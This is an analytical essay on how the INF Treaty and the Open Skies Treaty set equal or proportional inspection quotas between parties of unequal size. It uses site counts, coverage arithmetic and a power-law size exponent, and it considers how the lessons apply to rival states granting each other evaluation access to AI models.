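# Equal inspection quotas between unequal parties: the INF and Open Skies treaties as models for mutual access to AI models

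## What the two treaties inspected and how unequal the parties were

An inspection quota is the number of inspections that a party to an arms control agreement may carry out, or must accept, in a year. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the Treaty on Open Skies of 1992 both set such quotas between Washington and Moscow. Quotas might also serve two rival states that want to open their AI models to each other. If one state has more and better models, negotiators would have to decide whether both should get the same number of inspections and, if not, what the difference should depend on.

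A current AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and turn an input into an output. *Model access* means letting a foreign evaluator test such a model, and it comes in degrees. With prompts only, the evaluator sends text to a model that runs on the owner's computers and studies the replies. Partial internal access adds some view of what happens between prompt and reply, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word or the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. With the full weights, evaluators can run the model as often as they like, take it apart and retrain it. Unless they work on the owner's premises, they can also carry away a copy as good as the original. An *access session* is one agreed visit or test period in which a foreign evaluator examines one AI model, the counterpart of one missile inspection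 or one overflight.

### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union abolished a class of weapon, which the treaty text in the Federation of American Scientists archive defines as ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988. Each side then had eighteen months to destroy its shorter-range missiles (range up to 1,000 kilometres) and three years to destroy the rest, together with their launchers. The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice, as the United States did in 2019.

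No arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union had included on-site inspection before the INF Treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and neither government had a body to do the work. On 15 January 1988, Reagan ordered his Secretary of Defense to set one up, which became the On-Site Inspection Agency (Federation of American Scientists, *A New Treaty, A New Agency*). Its Soviet counterpart was the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center under General Vladimir Medvedev of the strategic rocket forces, The Moscow Times (2012) reported. Both bodies sent inspectors abroad and escorted the other side's inspectors at home.

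Under the INF treaty, each side declared its missiles, launchers and sites as of 1 November 1987, then updated the list when the treaty took effect and every six months after that. A *baseline inspection* was a one-time visit to a declared site to check the data given when the treaty took effect. Both sides had to complete all of these visits between the 30th and the 90th day after that date. When a party later closed a base, the other could return within sixty days to confirm the closure. Each side was also required to send inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles, whereas every other kind of inspection in the treaty was optional.

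The yearly quota applied only to *short-notice inspections*, in which the visiting team named the site after arriving in the country. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities* describes the procedure as reporters saw it at an American rehearsal. The hosts would have 16 hours' warning before a Soviet team landed near Washington or in San Francisco. Once the team named its site, the Americans would have nine hours to get it there, by military transport plane if necessary. Both parties had the same quota, which fell in steps over thirteen years. The right to inspect then ended, but the ban on the missiles remained in force.

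Under *portal monitoring*, resident inspectors permanently watched what left a factory. The Americans chose the Votkinsk plant near the Urals, which had made the banned SS-20. The plant still made the SS-25, a larger missile that the treaty allowed, so an SS-20 might have left inside an SS-25's casing. The United States had no plant in that position, but the treaty still gave the Soviet side an equal right to monitor a former missile plant in Magna, Utah. Thirty Soviet inspectors moved there in June 1988, as The Moscow Times described in *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

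A *basing country* was a third country that hosted American or Soviet INF missiles. The treaty extended each side's inspection rights to these countries, so Soviet teams went to Belgium and West Germany, among others, and American teams went to Czechoslovakia and East Germany.

### The Treaty on Open Skies

Open Skies was meant to build confidence by making armed forces visible, and it did not require the parties to destroy any weapons. Each party agreed to let the other parties' unarmed aircraft fly over its territory and photograph it. *The Treaty on Open Skies*, Thomson's paper from the Los Alamos laboratory, records that the United States and twenty-four other countries signed in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. They came from NATO and the former Warsaw Pact, the alliance that the Soviet Union had led. The treaty took effect almost ten years later, on 1 January 2002. *Open Skies* (2004), a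 study by Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, attributes the delay to Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, which did not ratify until 2000 and 2001. The treaty is still in force, but its two largest members have left, the United States in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

Under the Open Skies Treaty, each government ran its own flights. When the observing state brought its own aircraft, an official of the observed state sat on board. Every party could see the photographs, including those that had no part in the flight. This differed greatly from the INF Treaty, under which inspectors reported to their own government.

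The Open Skies Treaty uses two terms for quotas where the INF Treaty needed one. According to the definitions reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), a state's *passive quota* is the number of observation flights it must accept over its territory each year, and its *active quota* is the number it may carry out over others. A Canadian flight over Ukraine uses up one unit of Canada's active quota and one of Ukraine's passive quota. With some two dozen members, a state's two quotas can differ in complicated ways. In a treaty between two states, each side's active quota is the other's passive quota, and an AI agreement between two rivals would be of this simpler kind.

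### How unequal the parties were

The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, or about 2.2 Soviet missiles for each American one. *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, a summary in an online archive of nuclear history, gives both figures and the total of 2,692. The official American inspection history, in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists, gives the same Soviet figure.

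In Open Skies the inequality was one of land. Russia and Belarus, which the treaty treats as a single unit for quotas, cover about 17.3 million square kilometres, and the United States covers about 9.8 million, a ratio of nearly 1.8 to 1. (The Soviet Union that signed the INF Treaty was larger still, at about 22.4 million.)

Yet each treaty gave the two largest parties the same headline quota. The effect of equal quotas on unequal parties can be measured by *coverage*, the number of inspections a year divided by the number of things that could be inspected, or by territory. If each side may make ten inspections a year, coverage is 2.2 times as high for a side with 846 missiles as for one with 1,846, so the side with the smaller arsenal is watched more closely. By the same arithmetic, equal numbers of flights cover the United States about 1.8 times as densely as they cover Russia and Belarus,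 before accounting for how far each flight may go.

A drafter who wants to correct for this needs a rule that turns relative size into relative quotas. The simplest is a power law. If the sizes of states A and B are S_A and S_B, and each must accept a quota Q, then

Q_A / Q_B = (S_A / S_B)^s

where s is the *size exponent*. At s = 0 the quotas are equal whatever the sizes. At s = 1 they are in strict proportion, so the missile figures would have obliged the Soviet Union to accept 2.2 inspections for each one in the United States. At s = ½ the ratio would have been about 1.5. Both treaties set s at 0 for the largest pair, at least on the face of the text.

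Size is easy to compare because both sides can count missiles and measure land, but openness has no such unit. Dunay's *The Treaty on Open Skies in Force* argued that the two societies differed markedly in transparency throughout the Cold War, so any increase in it was worth more to one side and more dangerous to the other. Satellites added another inequality. There were none in 1955, but from the 1960s the two leading nuclear powers had them, and for some time almost no other country did. An overflight in 2002 could therefore give a small state without satellites a good deal of information that Washington already had.

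### The 1955 proposal

The idea of mutual overflights was by then almost half a century old, and the first proposal for them is the clearest case of identical access with unequal value. On 21 July 1955, at a four-power summit in Geneva, President Dwight Eisenhower addressed the Soviet delegation directly. In his *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955), he proposed identical terms for both countries: each would give the other complete blueprints of its military establishments and let the other photograph its territory from the air.

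Eisenhower's own government did not expect both sides to gain equally. Dulles (1955), in *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, drafted the day before, told Washington that the military advisers agreed "we would gain more information than would Soviets". Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was enthusiastic. The telegram is good evidence because Dulles was writing in secret to his own department and had no reason to exaggerate or hide the plan's fairness. He also expected the offer to weaken the Soviet slogan "ban the bomb".

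The information had a military use. Dunay cites the verification scholar Allan Krass, who argued that in 1955 the United States had the weapons to strike Soviet nuclear forces and lacked only accurate data on where the targets were. Dunay doubts that any American politician planned such a strike, but Soviet planners could hardly rely on that, and secrecy about locations was part of what protected Soviet forces. American bases and factories were much easier to learn about without overflights.

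Premier Nikolai Bulganin, who was in the chair, said that the Soviet government would study the plan. Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, then walked up to Eisenhower at the buffet and disagreed with Bulganin, as Eisenhower later told his advisers, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). Bohlen (1955), the American ambassador to Moscow, called the reaction "100 percent negative" in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*. Khrushchev thought the plan would only let both intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had, and would leave armaments unchanged. Eisenhower suggested to Marshal Georgy Zhukov that he would have paid a great many rubles for good aerial photographs during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev replied that this was true in wartime.

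In Bohlen's notes of that conversation, Khrushchev spoke of intelligence gathering "on both sides" and never objected that the Americans would learn more. The Congressional Research Service (2017) does say the Soviet Union believed they would, and that belief fits what else is known about Soviet secrecy, but the plainest contemporary statement of it came from the Americans.

Bulganin's own objections were about scope. He told the Supreme Soviet in August that both countries were so vast that anyone could hide anything in them. This was an odd objection for him to make, because the Soviet Union, as the larger country, had more room to hide things and so more to gain from incomplete coverage. His other objection was better. The plan covered only the territory of the two powers, and the United States had forces and bases in many other countries. *Open Skies* (Boulden, 1990) quotes his letter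 to Eisenhower of 19 September, in which he insisted that aerial photography should extend to forces in those countries too. An exchange that opened the whole of the Soviet Union but left out American bases abroad would have been unequal in what it opened, however many flights there were.

Boulden also records a Soviet objection to inspection coming before disarmament. In October the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, showed some willingness to accept aerial photography, but only in the final stage of an agreement that reduced armaments and eliminated atomic weapons. On this view, inspection without disarmament was just reconnaissance. The INF Treaty later met this objection completely, since every inspection under it checked on the destruction of something, but the Open Skies Treaty did not meet it at all.

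The Americans soon had reason to doubt that the more secretive side always loses from equal access. In 1958 the chemist George Kistiakowsky took part in further talks with the Soviet Union on surprise attack, then reported privately to Eisenhower. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records that he had come to fear inspection would expose how American striking forces were deployed and protected, and would give the Soviet side a "great net advantage" if inspection then failed to give warning of an attack. He thought the danger especially great with ballistic missiles. Soviet society was no more open than it had been in 1955, but the weapons had changed, so an attacker could use the same facts differently.

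The value of an inspection depends on what the inspecting state doesn't already know and what it could do with the information. Both can differ between two states with identical inspection rights, and both can change within a few years. The difference would be large for AI models if one state's companies sold their models to the public while its rival kept its best models unreleased. The rival could already send prompts to the public models at any time for a small fee, so a prompts-only inspection of them would add little. The same inspection of the rival's unreleased models would be the other state's first look at them.

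The Soviet refusal lasted three decades, until a 1986 conference in Stockholm on military confidence-building. Dunay and colleagues describe Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev arriving twenty days before the close to announce that Moscow would accept inspection on the ground and from the air. Bulganin's complaint about foreign bases remained, and the drafters of both later treaties dealt with it. The INF Treaty let inspectors into the basing countries. Open Skies included the allies as full parties, so an American base in Germany was open to overflight just as a base in Russia was.

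## Deciding what is open to inspection

Negotiators have to settle what inspectors may look at before they can argue about how often inspectors may come. The INF Treaty limited inspectors to a list of sites. The Open Skies Treaty opened the entire territory of every party to observation flights and let the observing state choose where to fly.

### The INF list

The INF Treaty's list of declared sites was in the Memorandum of Understanding, a data annex that formed part of the treaty. The State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* reproduces it. For every missile base, the two governments gave the coordinates, a diagram of the boundary and the number of missiles and launchers inside. At Schwäbisch Gmünd in West Germany, the Americans declared 40 Pershing II missiles, four of them spares, and 36 launchers. At Postavy, in what is now Belarus, the Soviet side declared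 nine SS-20s, nine launchers and nine shelters. The Americans even declared Woensdrecht, a Dutch base that held no missiles. The list also included repair shops, storage depots, training sites, test ranges and factories.

Both governments recorded the length, diameter and weight of each type of missile, and these figures determined what inspectors could examine. At a listed site, they could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item. Each side sent a team to take its own measurements. The American team measured a missile, a launcher and a piece of equipment picked at random from each Soviet type, and its results became the standard for every later American inspection. This account comes from *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history by Harahan, the inspection agency's historian.

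Each side learned of most changes well before the next six-monthly update. A party had to give 30 days' notice before it closed a base. It had 48 hours to report that it had destroyed missiles or finished moving them between sites, and no move could take longer than 25 days. Under Article VIII, a banned missile had to be at a listed place or on its way between two of them. Neither side could open new bases or redraw the boundaries of old ones.

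The first version of the list gave 133 Soviet sites and 34 American ones, and the update at entry into force gave 130 and 31. Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, explains that the first version left out the American facilities for destroying missiles and counted some support facilities twice when they shared a site. These corrections were clerical, but they show that the number of sites depends partly on how a government chooses to count.

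### The baseline round

During the baseline inspections, from 1 July to 29 August 1988, each side could visit every site on the other's list except the missile factories. The table shows what each side had declared and how many inspections it received, using Harahan's counts.

| | Soviet Union | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed sites | 130 | 31 | 4.2 |
| Missiles | 1,846 | 846 | 2.2 |
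| Launchers | 825 | 289 | 2.9 |
| All items under the treaty | 5,439 | 2,332 | 2.3 |
| Baseline inspections received | 114 | 31 | 3.7 |

The first American team flew to Moscow and chose the SS-20 base at Rechitsa in Byelorussia. The base commander briefed the ten inspectors from a site diagram marked with the number of missiles and launchers. The inspectors went through the whole base in about eight of the 24 hours allowed. The American and Soviet team leaders signed a report of what the team had counted. Such reports contained only facts. Richter notes that neither inspectors nor escorts could say whether a party had complied with the treaty, because the governments kept that judgement for themselves.

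On the same day, 72 Soviet inspectors landed at Travis Air Force Base in California. Fifty had come for baseline inspections and the rest to set up monitoring at the Magna factory. The first sites they chose to inspect included a former launcher factory in San Diego and a missile depot in Utah. Three days later, Soviet teams began inspecting the American bases in West Germany.

By the end of August, American teams had inspected 129 of the 130 Soviet sites, sometimes covering more than one in a single inspection. They did not inspect Votkinsk, where portal monitoring had begun instead. Altogether the two sides saw and recorded 7,681 items, about 1 per cent fewer than the 7,771 they had declared. Some of the difference may be because the Soviet side began destroying missiles on 22 July, before the inspections ended.

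Richter concludes that the inspections generally confirmed the declared data. This is good evidence that the listed sites held what each government had declared there. It is weaker evidence of candour, because each government had drawn up its own list and had months to prepare for the visits, including with mock inspections. No number of visits to listed sites could show that the list was complete. Three weeks after the round ended, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the director of the American agency, said only that inspectors came back more confident about compliance "at that particular site".

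### Proportion without a ratio

Each side had the right to inspect every listed site of the other once. The Soviet Union had more sites, so it accepted 3.7 times as many baseline inspections as the United States, and the two sides did not have to negotiate that number. According to the State Department, the United States held from the start of the talks that any agreement must provide for equality "both in limits and rights".

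Letting each side check the other's declaration is an easier way to reach proportionality than writing a ratio into a treaty. A Soviet negotiator who agreed to accept four visits for every one he could make would have had to defend that figure in Moscow, but he could agree to mutual checks of declarations without having anything awkward to defend. If size is measured by number of sites, the size exponent in the power law was 1 for these inspections, and coverage was equal on both sides. The treaty's yearly quota of short-notice inspections, by contrast, was the same number for both.

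However, the number of sites is only one measure of size, and it need not follow the number of weapons. The Soviet side kept about 14 missiles at each site on average, and the American side about 27. In the baseline round, the Soviet side received 3.7 times as many inspections as the American side but had only 2.2 times as many missiles, which corresponds to a size exponent of about 1.7. It received the extra inspections because it had spread its missiles more thinly across sites. A party that expects such a round therefore has a reason to concentrate its weapons before it writes its list. The INF parties had little chance to do this, because the first data exchange used figures from five weeks before the signing, and the treaty then froze the number of bases.

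Proportional access also puts a heavier burden on the side with fewer sites, since it has to make more visits. In sixty days the U.S. Air Force flew 54 missions from Frankfurt to Moscow and 31 from Japan to Ulan-Ude in eastern Siberia. Harahan records that at times fewer than 15 of the agency's 120 staff remained at headquarters.

### What the list exempted

The treaty excluded two kinds of listed site from these visits. Inspectors could not enter a missile production facility in the baseline round, under the yearly quota or after it closed. They also could not visit research and development launch sites, where a party fired booster rockets to test other equipment.

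The treaty's articles do not explain why missile factories were exempt from inspection. One likely reason is that inspectors would have learned about weapons outside the treaty, since Votkinsk was still assembling the SS-25 and the Magna plant was still making rocket motors. The absence of banned missiles, which neither side could keep at a factory from thirty days after the treaty took effect, is a weaker explanation because the same rule applied to launcher factories and test ranges, and inspectors did visit those. Portal monitoring revealed much less than a walk through the factory, but it applied only to ballistic missile plants, so neither side could watch what left a cruise missile factory.

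The launch sites were exempt from inspection under certain conditions. The boosters had to use different stages from those of the banned missiles, and the launchers had to be fixed and above ground. Neither side could have more than 35 launchers, and each had to announce a launch ten days ahead. Again the articles give no reason for the exemption. The boosters were not weapons, and the conditions made it hard to turn them into weapons without being detected by satellite, so there was less need to inspect them. The two sides were probably also somewhat reluctant to show a rival the equipment they were testing. The exemption had the same terms for both sides, but it mostly benefited the Americans. Richter counts eleven American launch sites and two Soviet ones, with 30 American booster systems and five Soviet ones.

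The list also left out missiles that belonged to allies. West Germany owned 72 Pershing IA missiles, while East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria owned Soviet types that the treaty banned for the Soviet Union. Moscow wanted a multilateral treaty that covered the German missiles, but Washington insisted on a bilateral one. Chancellor Helmut Kohl settled the matter by promising to scrap the German missiles unilaterally. The allies destroyed their missiles between 1991 and 2002, and no INF inspector checked this.

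### Undeclared sites

The most serious gap was that no article gave either side the right to inspect places that neither government had listed. Even if American analysts suspected that the Soviet Union was hiding SS-20s at an unlisted depot, they had no right to go there. Lajoie said that the INF system was "not an anytime/anywhere regime".

The analysts could still watch the depot by satellite, and Article XII forbade the Soviet side to interfere with the satellite or hide missiles from it. If a single SS-20 appeared, it would be a violation whatever its purpose, because Article VIII allowed no banned missile outside the listed places. Washington could then raise the matter in the Special Verification Commission, a joint body that met in Geneva to settle compliance questions. But the commission needed both sides to agree, so it could not make the Soviet side open the depot.

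The INF Treaty's drafters tried to stop the parties from hiding missiles in two of the more obvious places. The first was a former base, which a party might have declared empty and then quietly used again. Former bases stayed open to short-notice inspection for thirteen years. The second was a base for road-mobile missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed. An SS-20 might have stood unnoticed there beside an SS-25. For up to three years, each side could ask the other, six times a year, to open the shelter roofs at such a base within six hours and leave the missiles in view until twelve hours after the request. In practice, this rule applied to Soviet bases.

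These rules depended on satellites. A list would be much riskier for a state that could not find out for itself what the other side had left off.

### The whole territory under Open Skies

Open Skies let its parties observe any point on each other's territory, so there was no list of sites that could be incomplete. Dunay and colleagues call this right the essence of the treaty. The observed state could object to a flight plan on grounds of flight safety, but it could not close an area to keep something secret. The treaty protected secrets by limiting the resolution of the cameras, which could show what kind of vehicle was parked at a base but not the details of its construction. Roofs also hid most of what an INF inspector could see by walking into a building.

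This was a hard decision for the United States because the treaty would open its home territory to extensive aerial inspection for the first time. In 1989 the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies assessed the risk and cautiously concluded that they could accept one Warsaw Pact flight a week, given enough notice.

For the Soviet Union, the difficult question was Siberia and the Far East. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in November 1990, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals, and its inspectors could go no further east. Before the signing, the Soviet army moved some 57,300 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces out of that area. It also transferred three army divisions to the naval infantry, which in effect took them out of the treaty. After more than half a year of argument, Moscow agreed to report the location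 and quantity of the equipment it had moved. Inspectors still could not check the report, and most of the treaty's members had no satellites to check it with.

This episode is strong evidence against limiting inspection to a fixed area. The equipment had left the area lawfully, before the treaty was binding. Open Skies covered the places where it had gone, and Dunay and colleagues describe this as one reason NATO and the East European states came to value Open Skies more.

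It was also a reason for Moscow to refuse. The Soviet negotiators accepted flights over the Far East because they got the territory of the United States and Canada in return. Soviet strategists cared greatly about flying over the United States, and no other agreement let them do it. The exchange was fair in that each side opened the territory the other most wanted to see. It also shows that a rule with no exceptions can be easier to agree on than it looks. If either side had kept back a region, the other would have had a good argument for doing the same.

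The Soviet side also asked for flights over military bases in countries outside the treaty, such as the American bases in the Philippines. This repeated Bulganin's objection of 1955. The United States refused, and the Soviet side dropped the demand late in the talks. Dunay and colleagues attribute this to the American refusal and to the demand being unworkable anyway. The Philippines had not joined the negotiations, and the United States and the Soviet Union could not open its airspace on its behalf. Even for the INF inspections, the United States had needed a separate agreement with five allies before Soviet teams could enter their territory. Open Skies therefore covered American bases only where the host country was a party, which excluded those in Asia. This favoured the United States, which had many more overseas bases than the Soviet Union.

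### Choosing between a list and a territory

A list allows close inspection, because the parties can agree exactly what an inspector may open and measure, and everything outside the list stays private. But a list favours the side that is better at concealment. The Soviet Union had more places to hide a missile, and the United States accepted that disadvantage because its satellites reduced it. Opening a whole territory removes the advantage of leaving something off a declaration. It favours states that know least about their neighbours, but they can see only what is out in the open. A very large state also keeps some of its advantage in concealment, because coverage there is thinner.

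Aerial and ground inspection can work together. In 1990 the United States and Canada wanted to add aerial inspection to the treaty on conventional forces, arguing that it would allow 25 to 30 per cent fewer ground inspections. Germany and Britain doubted that this could be settled in time, and the negotiators dropped it. The argument is still sound, because inspectors who can search widely from the air need fewer ground visits to check what they find.

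Two states opening AI models to each other would naturally start with a list, since an evaluator needs a particular model to test. Each side could declare its models above an agreed level of capability, and the other could have one access session with each. The side with more models would then host more sessions, without the treaty having to set a ratio. The treaty would need a rule for counting models, because a company may offer one model in several versions, and a state with six versions could owe one session or six. Omissions would also be harder to detect than in a list of missile bases, because satellites cannot photograph a file of weights.

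## Setting the yearly number: equal or in proportion to size

The baseline round needed no quota because each side's list of sites determined the number of visits. For the short-notice inspections that followed, the INF negotiators gave both sides the same quota of 20 inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Short-Notice Inspections*, a chapter of the official inspection history, gives the total as 185 for each side over thirteen years.

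The yearly INF quota fell as there was less to inspect. During the first three years, both sides were still destroying and moving missiles. After that, inspectors would mostly be visiting sites that should have been empty. The quota fell equally for both sides, so the reductions did not adjust for the difference between their arsenals.

### Coverage under the INF quota

| Years of the treaty | Inspections a year, each side | Share of 130 Soviet sites | Share of 31 American sites |
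|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 20 | 15% | 65% |
| 4 to 8 | 15 | 12% | 48% |
| 9 to 13 | 10 | 8% | 32% |

The percentages come from dividing the quota by the number of sites each side had listed when the treaty took effect, and the treaty itself does not state them. They are slightly low because the site counts include the missile factories that were exempt from the quota. By the same calculation, the quota allowed about 1.4 visits per Soviet site and six per American site over the thirteen years.

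How much this gap mattered depends on how widely a government would have cheated. A violation at a single site would have been much safer for the Soviet Union than for the United States. Suppose the Soviet Union had kept banned missiles at one of its 130 listed sites, and the Americans had picked 20 different sites at random each year. The chance of the Americans visiting that site within three years would have been 1 − (110/130)³, or about 39 per cent. If the United States had kept banned missiles at one of its 31 sites, the Soviet chance would have been 1 − (11/31)³, or about 96 per cent.

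If the cheating had been widespread, with banned missiles at about a tenth of the listed sites (13 of 130 in the Soviet Union or 3 of 31 in the United States), twenty random visits in a single year would have found at least one site with banned missiles with a probability of about 90 per cent in the Soviet Union and 96 per cent in the United States. The gap almost disappears because, when there are many violations to find, the number of visits matters much more than the share of sites visited. An opinion poll of a thousand people works about as well in a large country as in a small one for the same reason.

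So the equal quota put the United States at only a slight disadvantage if it mainly feared a large hidden reserve of SS-20s, and at a greater one if it feared a single hidden base. A large reserve was the greater military danger. Assuming that inspectors chose sites at random is also pessimistic, since American satellites could suggest which sites to visit.

Equal quotas also created unequal work for the hosts. The Soviet side had to be ready to fly an inspection team from Moscow to any of 72 missile bases and support sites in the western Soviet Union within nine hours. The Americans had far fewer places to prepare, but inspectors were likely to visit each one more often.

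### NATO's plan for flights in proportion to land

The Open Skies negotiators began from the opposite principle. President George Bush revived Eisenhower's idea in a speech in Texas on 12 May 1989. His administration had first considered a treaty with only the Soviet Union, but the Canadian prime minister, Brian Mulroney, persuaded Bush to invite the allies on both sides. According to Dunay and colleagues, Bush had not briefed the NATO governments beforehand, so the alliance had to work out what it was proposing over the following months.

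The paper that NATO adopted in December 1989 based each country's quota on its geographic size. Large countries would accept several flights a month, and every country, however small, would accept at least one a quarter. A second rule was that the totals for the two alliances should roughly correspond, as should the totals for the Soviet Union and for the North American members of NATO.

When foreign ministers met in Ottawa on 12 February 1990, the Associated Press described the plan as two to three flights a week over the Soviet Union and about one a week over the United States (*Soviets Back Bush Idea of Unarmed Air Surveillance*, Los Angeles Times). The Soviet Union had about 2.3 times as much land as the United States. In the power law, a flight ratio of two to one gives a size exponent of about 0.84, and three to one gives about 1.33. Strict proportion to land area is an exponent of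 1, so the plan was proportional within the precision of the reported numbers.

One paper could include both proportion and parity because of Canada. The United States and Canada together cover about 19.8 million square kilometres, close to the Soviet Union's 22.4 million, so quotas in proportion to land would have given rough parity between the Soviet Union and North America. A NATO official could call this equal treatment, but a Soviet official might have compared his country with the United States alone, since that was the country Soviet strategists wanted to see. He would then have seen the Soviet Union accept two or three flights for every one it made over the United States.

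The American figure was probably based on how many flights the United States would accept, not on its land area. It equals one flight a week, the rate the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had judged tolerable, and the American government had settled its position by August 1989, months before the NATO paper. The alliance most likely then scaled that number up by land area to get a Soviet quota.

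### The Soviet demand for equal numbers

Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, said in Ottawa that Open Skies would work only if all countries could make an equal number of flights over each other's territory. Soviet officials then proposed 25 to 30 flights a year for each alliance, 16 of them over the Soviet Union. The United States offered to receive about 52 flights a year, with as many as 130 to 140 for each alliance. Both offers appear in a 1991 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the American Congress on technical questions. The Black Vault has a copy of the study.

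The two sides were therefore arguing about the number of flights as well as the ratio. Two to three flights a week come to between 104 and 156 a year, at least six times the 16 flights over Soviet territory that Moscow had in mind.

Both governments claimed to be defending equality. The joint statement from Ottawa had called for a regime on a "reciprocal and equitable basis". According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the Americans took this to mean equal opportunities and the same rules for everyone, while the Soviets thought a treaty should even out differences in capabilities and keep everyone's burden small. Soviet officials argued, for instance, that flying their own aircraft to North America would cost them prohibitively more than it would cost the other side to fly to the Soviet Union.

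There is a good deal of evidence that the Soviet demand for equal numbers was a more respectable way of asking for fewer flights. The Soviet negotiators also wanted closed areas and coarser cameras, and the Office of Technology Assessment found that they argued for the least intrusive option in every area. A government that cared only about equal status could have offered to match the American 52. But Moscow eventually accepted more than twice as many flights as it had first proposed, in a treaty that gave the United States the same number, which suggests that equal rank also mattered to it. The comparison is imperfect because the government that accepted the higher number was not the one that had proposed the lower.

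### From Budapest to Vienna

A working group on quotas and territorial limits made no real progress at Ottawa. After the talks moved to Budapest in April 1990, the Americans proposed replacing the totals for each alliance with quotas allocated between pairs of countries. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes this change to the gradual break-up of the Warsaw Pact.

Replacing alliance totals with quotas between pairs of countries made Moscow's position worse. Under alliance totals, Poland and Hungary would have counted as part of the Soviet side and could not have flown over the Soviet Union. Under the new quotas they might, if Moscow agreed. During NATO's discussions in 1989, France had predicted that the westward-leaning members of the Warsaw Pact might be more interested in flying over the Soviet Union than over Western Europe, and by the end of the Budapest round it was clearly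 right. Equal quotas for every state gained a new appeal for Moscow, because the flights all the others wanted now added up to far more than any quota based on land area.

Dunay and colleagues write that the differences over quotas narrowed somewhat at Budapest but were not resolved, and they give no figures. *Open Skies ready for takeoff*, an early 1992 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, lists five questions on which the delegations deadlocked: the number of flights, the choice of aircraft, the instruments, the places open to flights and the sharing of data. In June 1990 the British minister William Waldegrave told Parliament that his government hoped for an early sign of Soviet willingness to negotiate constructively (Hansard, *HC Deb 13 June 1990 vol 174 c263W*). The delegations did not meet again until September 1991.

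Political events in both capitals ended the deadlock, according to Peter Jones, a negotiator who later wrote a book about the talks and gave his account on Zeringue's blog (2014). Bush forced the American intelligence agencies to stop seeking a one-sided advantage, and the NATO governments reviewed their positions, hoping to bring Moscow back. The Soviet military bureaucracy still held out until the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, after which opponents of the treaty lost their posts. Jones concludes that only political leaders can overrule bureaucracies with an interest in the outcome.

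The Western concessions that Dunay and colleagues describe concerned data sharing, sensors and aircraft ownership. They say the difficult part of the quota negotiations was deciding who could fly over whom, since almost everyone wanted to fly over Russia and Ukraine. They do not identify a bargain that produced the quotas of 42 flights a year for the United States and 42 for Russia and Belarus together.

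The agreed quota of 42 flights was ten below the American offer of 52, so it was well within what the Pentagon had called tolerable. It was 2.6 times the Soviet offer of 16, but only about 40 per cent of 104, the lowest figure in NATO's plan. The negotiators made the two quotas equal mainly by lowering the larger one to a level that the United States could also accept. If they had instead raised the American quota to 104, Washington would have had to accept twice the number its own agencies had approved.

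### The quotas beside the land

Annex A of the treaty, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances*, sets the passive quotas at signature. It gives no land areas, so the areas in the table are rounded standard figures. Denmark's includes Greenland, Norway's includes Svalbard, and France's covers only its European territory. The last column is the quota divided by the area. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg count as one party for quotas and are listed as Benelux.

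| State or group | Area (thousand km²) | Passive quota | Flights a year per million km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Belarus | 17,300 | 42 | 2.4 |
| United States | 9,830 | 42 | 4.3 |
| Canada | 9,980 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Turkey | 780 | 12 | 15 |
| Ukraine | 604 | 12 | 20 |
| France | 550 | 12 | 22 |
| Germany | 357 | 12 | 34 |
| Italy | 301 | 12 | 40 |
| United Kingdom | 244 | 12 | 49 |
| Norway | 385 | 7 | 18 |
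| Denmark | 2,210 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Poland | 313 | 6 | 19 |
| Romania | 238 | 6 | 25 |
| Benelux | 75 | 6 | 80 |
| Spain | 506 | 4 | 7.9 |
| Greece | 132 | 4 | 30 |
| Czechoslovakia | 128 | 4 | 31 |
| Bulgaria | 111 | 4 | 36 |
| Iceland | 103 | 4 | 39 |
| Hungary | 93 | 4 | 43 |
| Portugal | 92 | 2 | 22 |

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, describes the quotas as "based loosely" on territory. The size exponent gives a way to check how loosely. Taking logarithms of the power law and solving for s gives

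s = ln(Q_A / Q_B) / ln(S_A / S_B)

The United States has a quota of 42 flights and an area of 9,830 thousand square kilometres, and Germany has a quota of 12 and an area of 357 thousand. The formula gives an exponent of 1.25 / 3.32, or about 0.38, which means that a country with twice the land accepts about 30 per cent more flights. Comparing the United States with the other European members that have a quota of 12 gives similar exponents, from 0.34 for the United Kingdom to 0.49 for Turkey.

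The exponent is very different for other pairs. It is 0 for the United States compared with Russia and Belarus combined, and 0.79 for the United States and Spain. No positive exponent fits Canada and the United States, because Canada is slightly larger but has less than a third of the quota. The same is true of Italy and Spain, because Italy is smaller but accepts three times as many flights.

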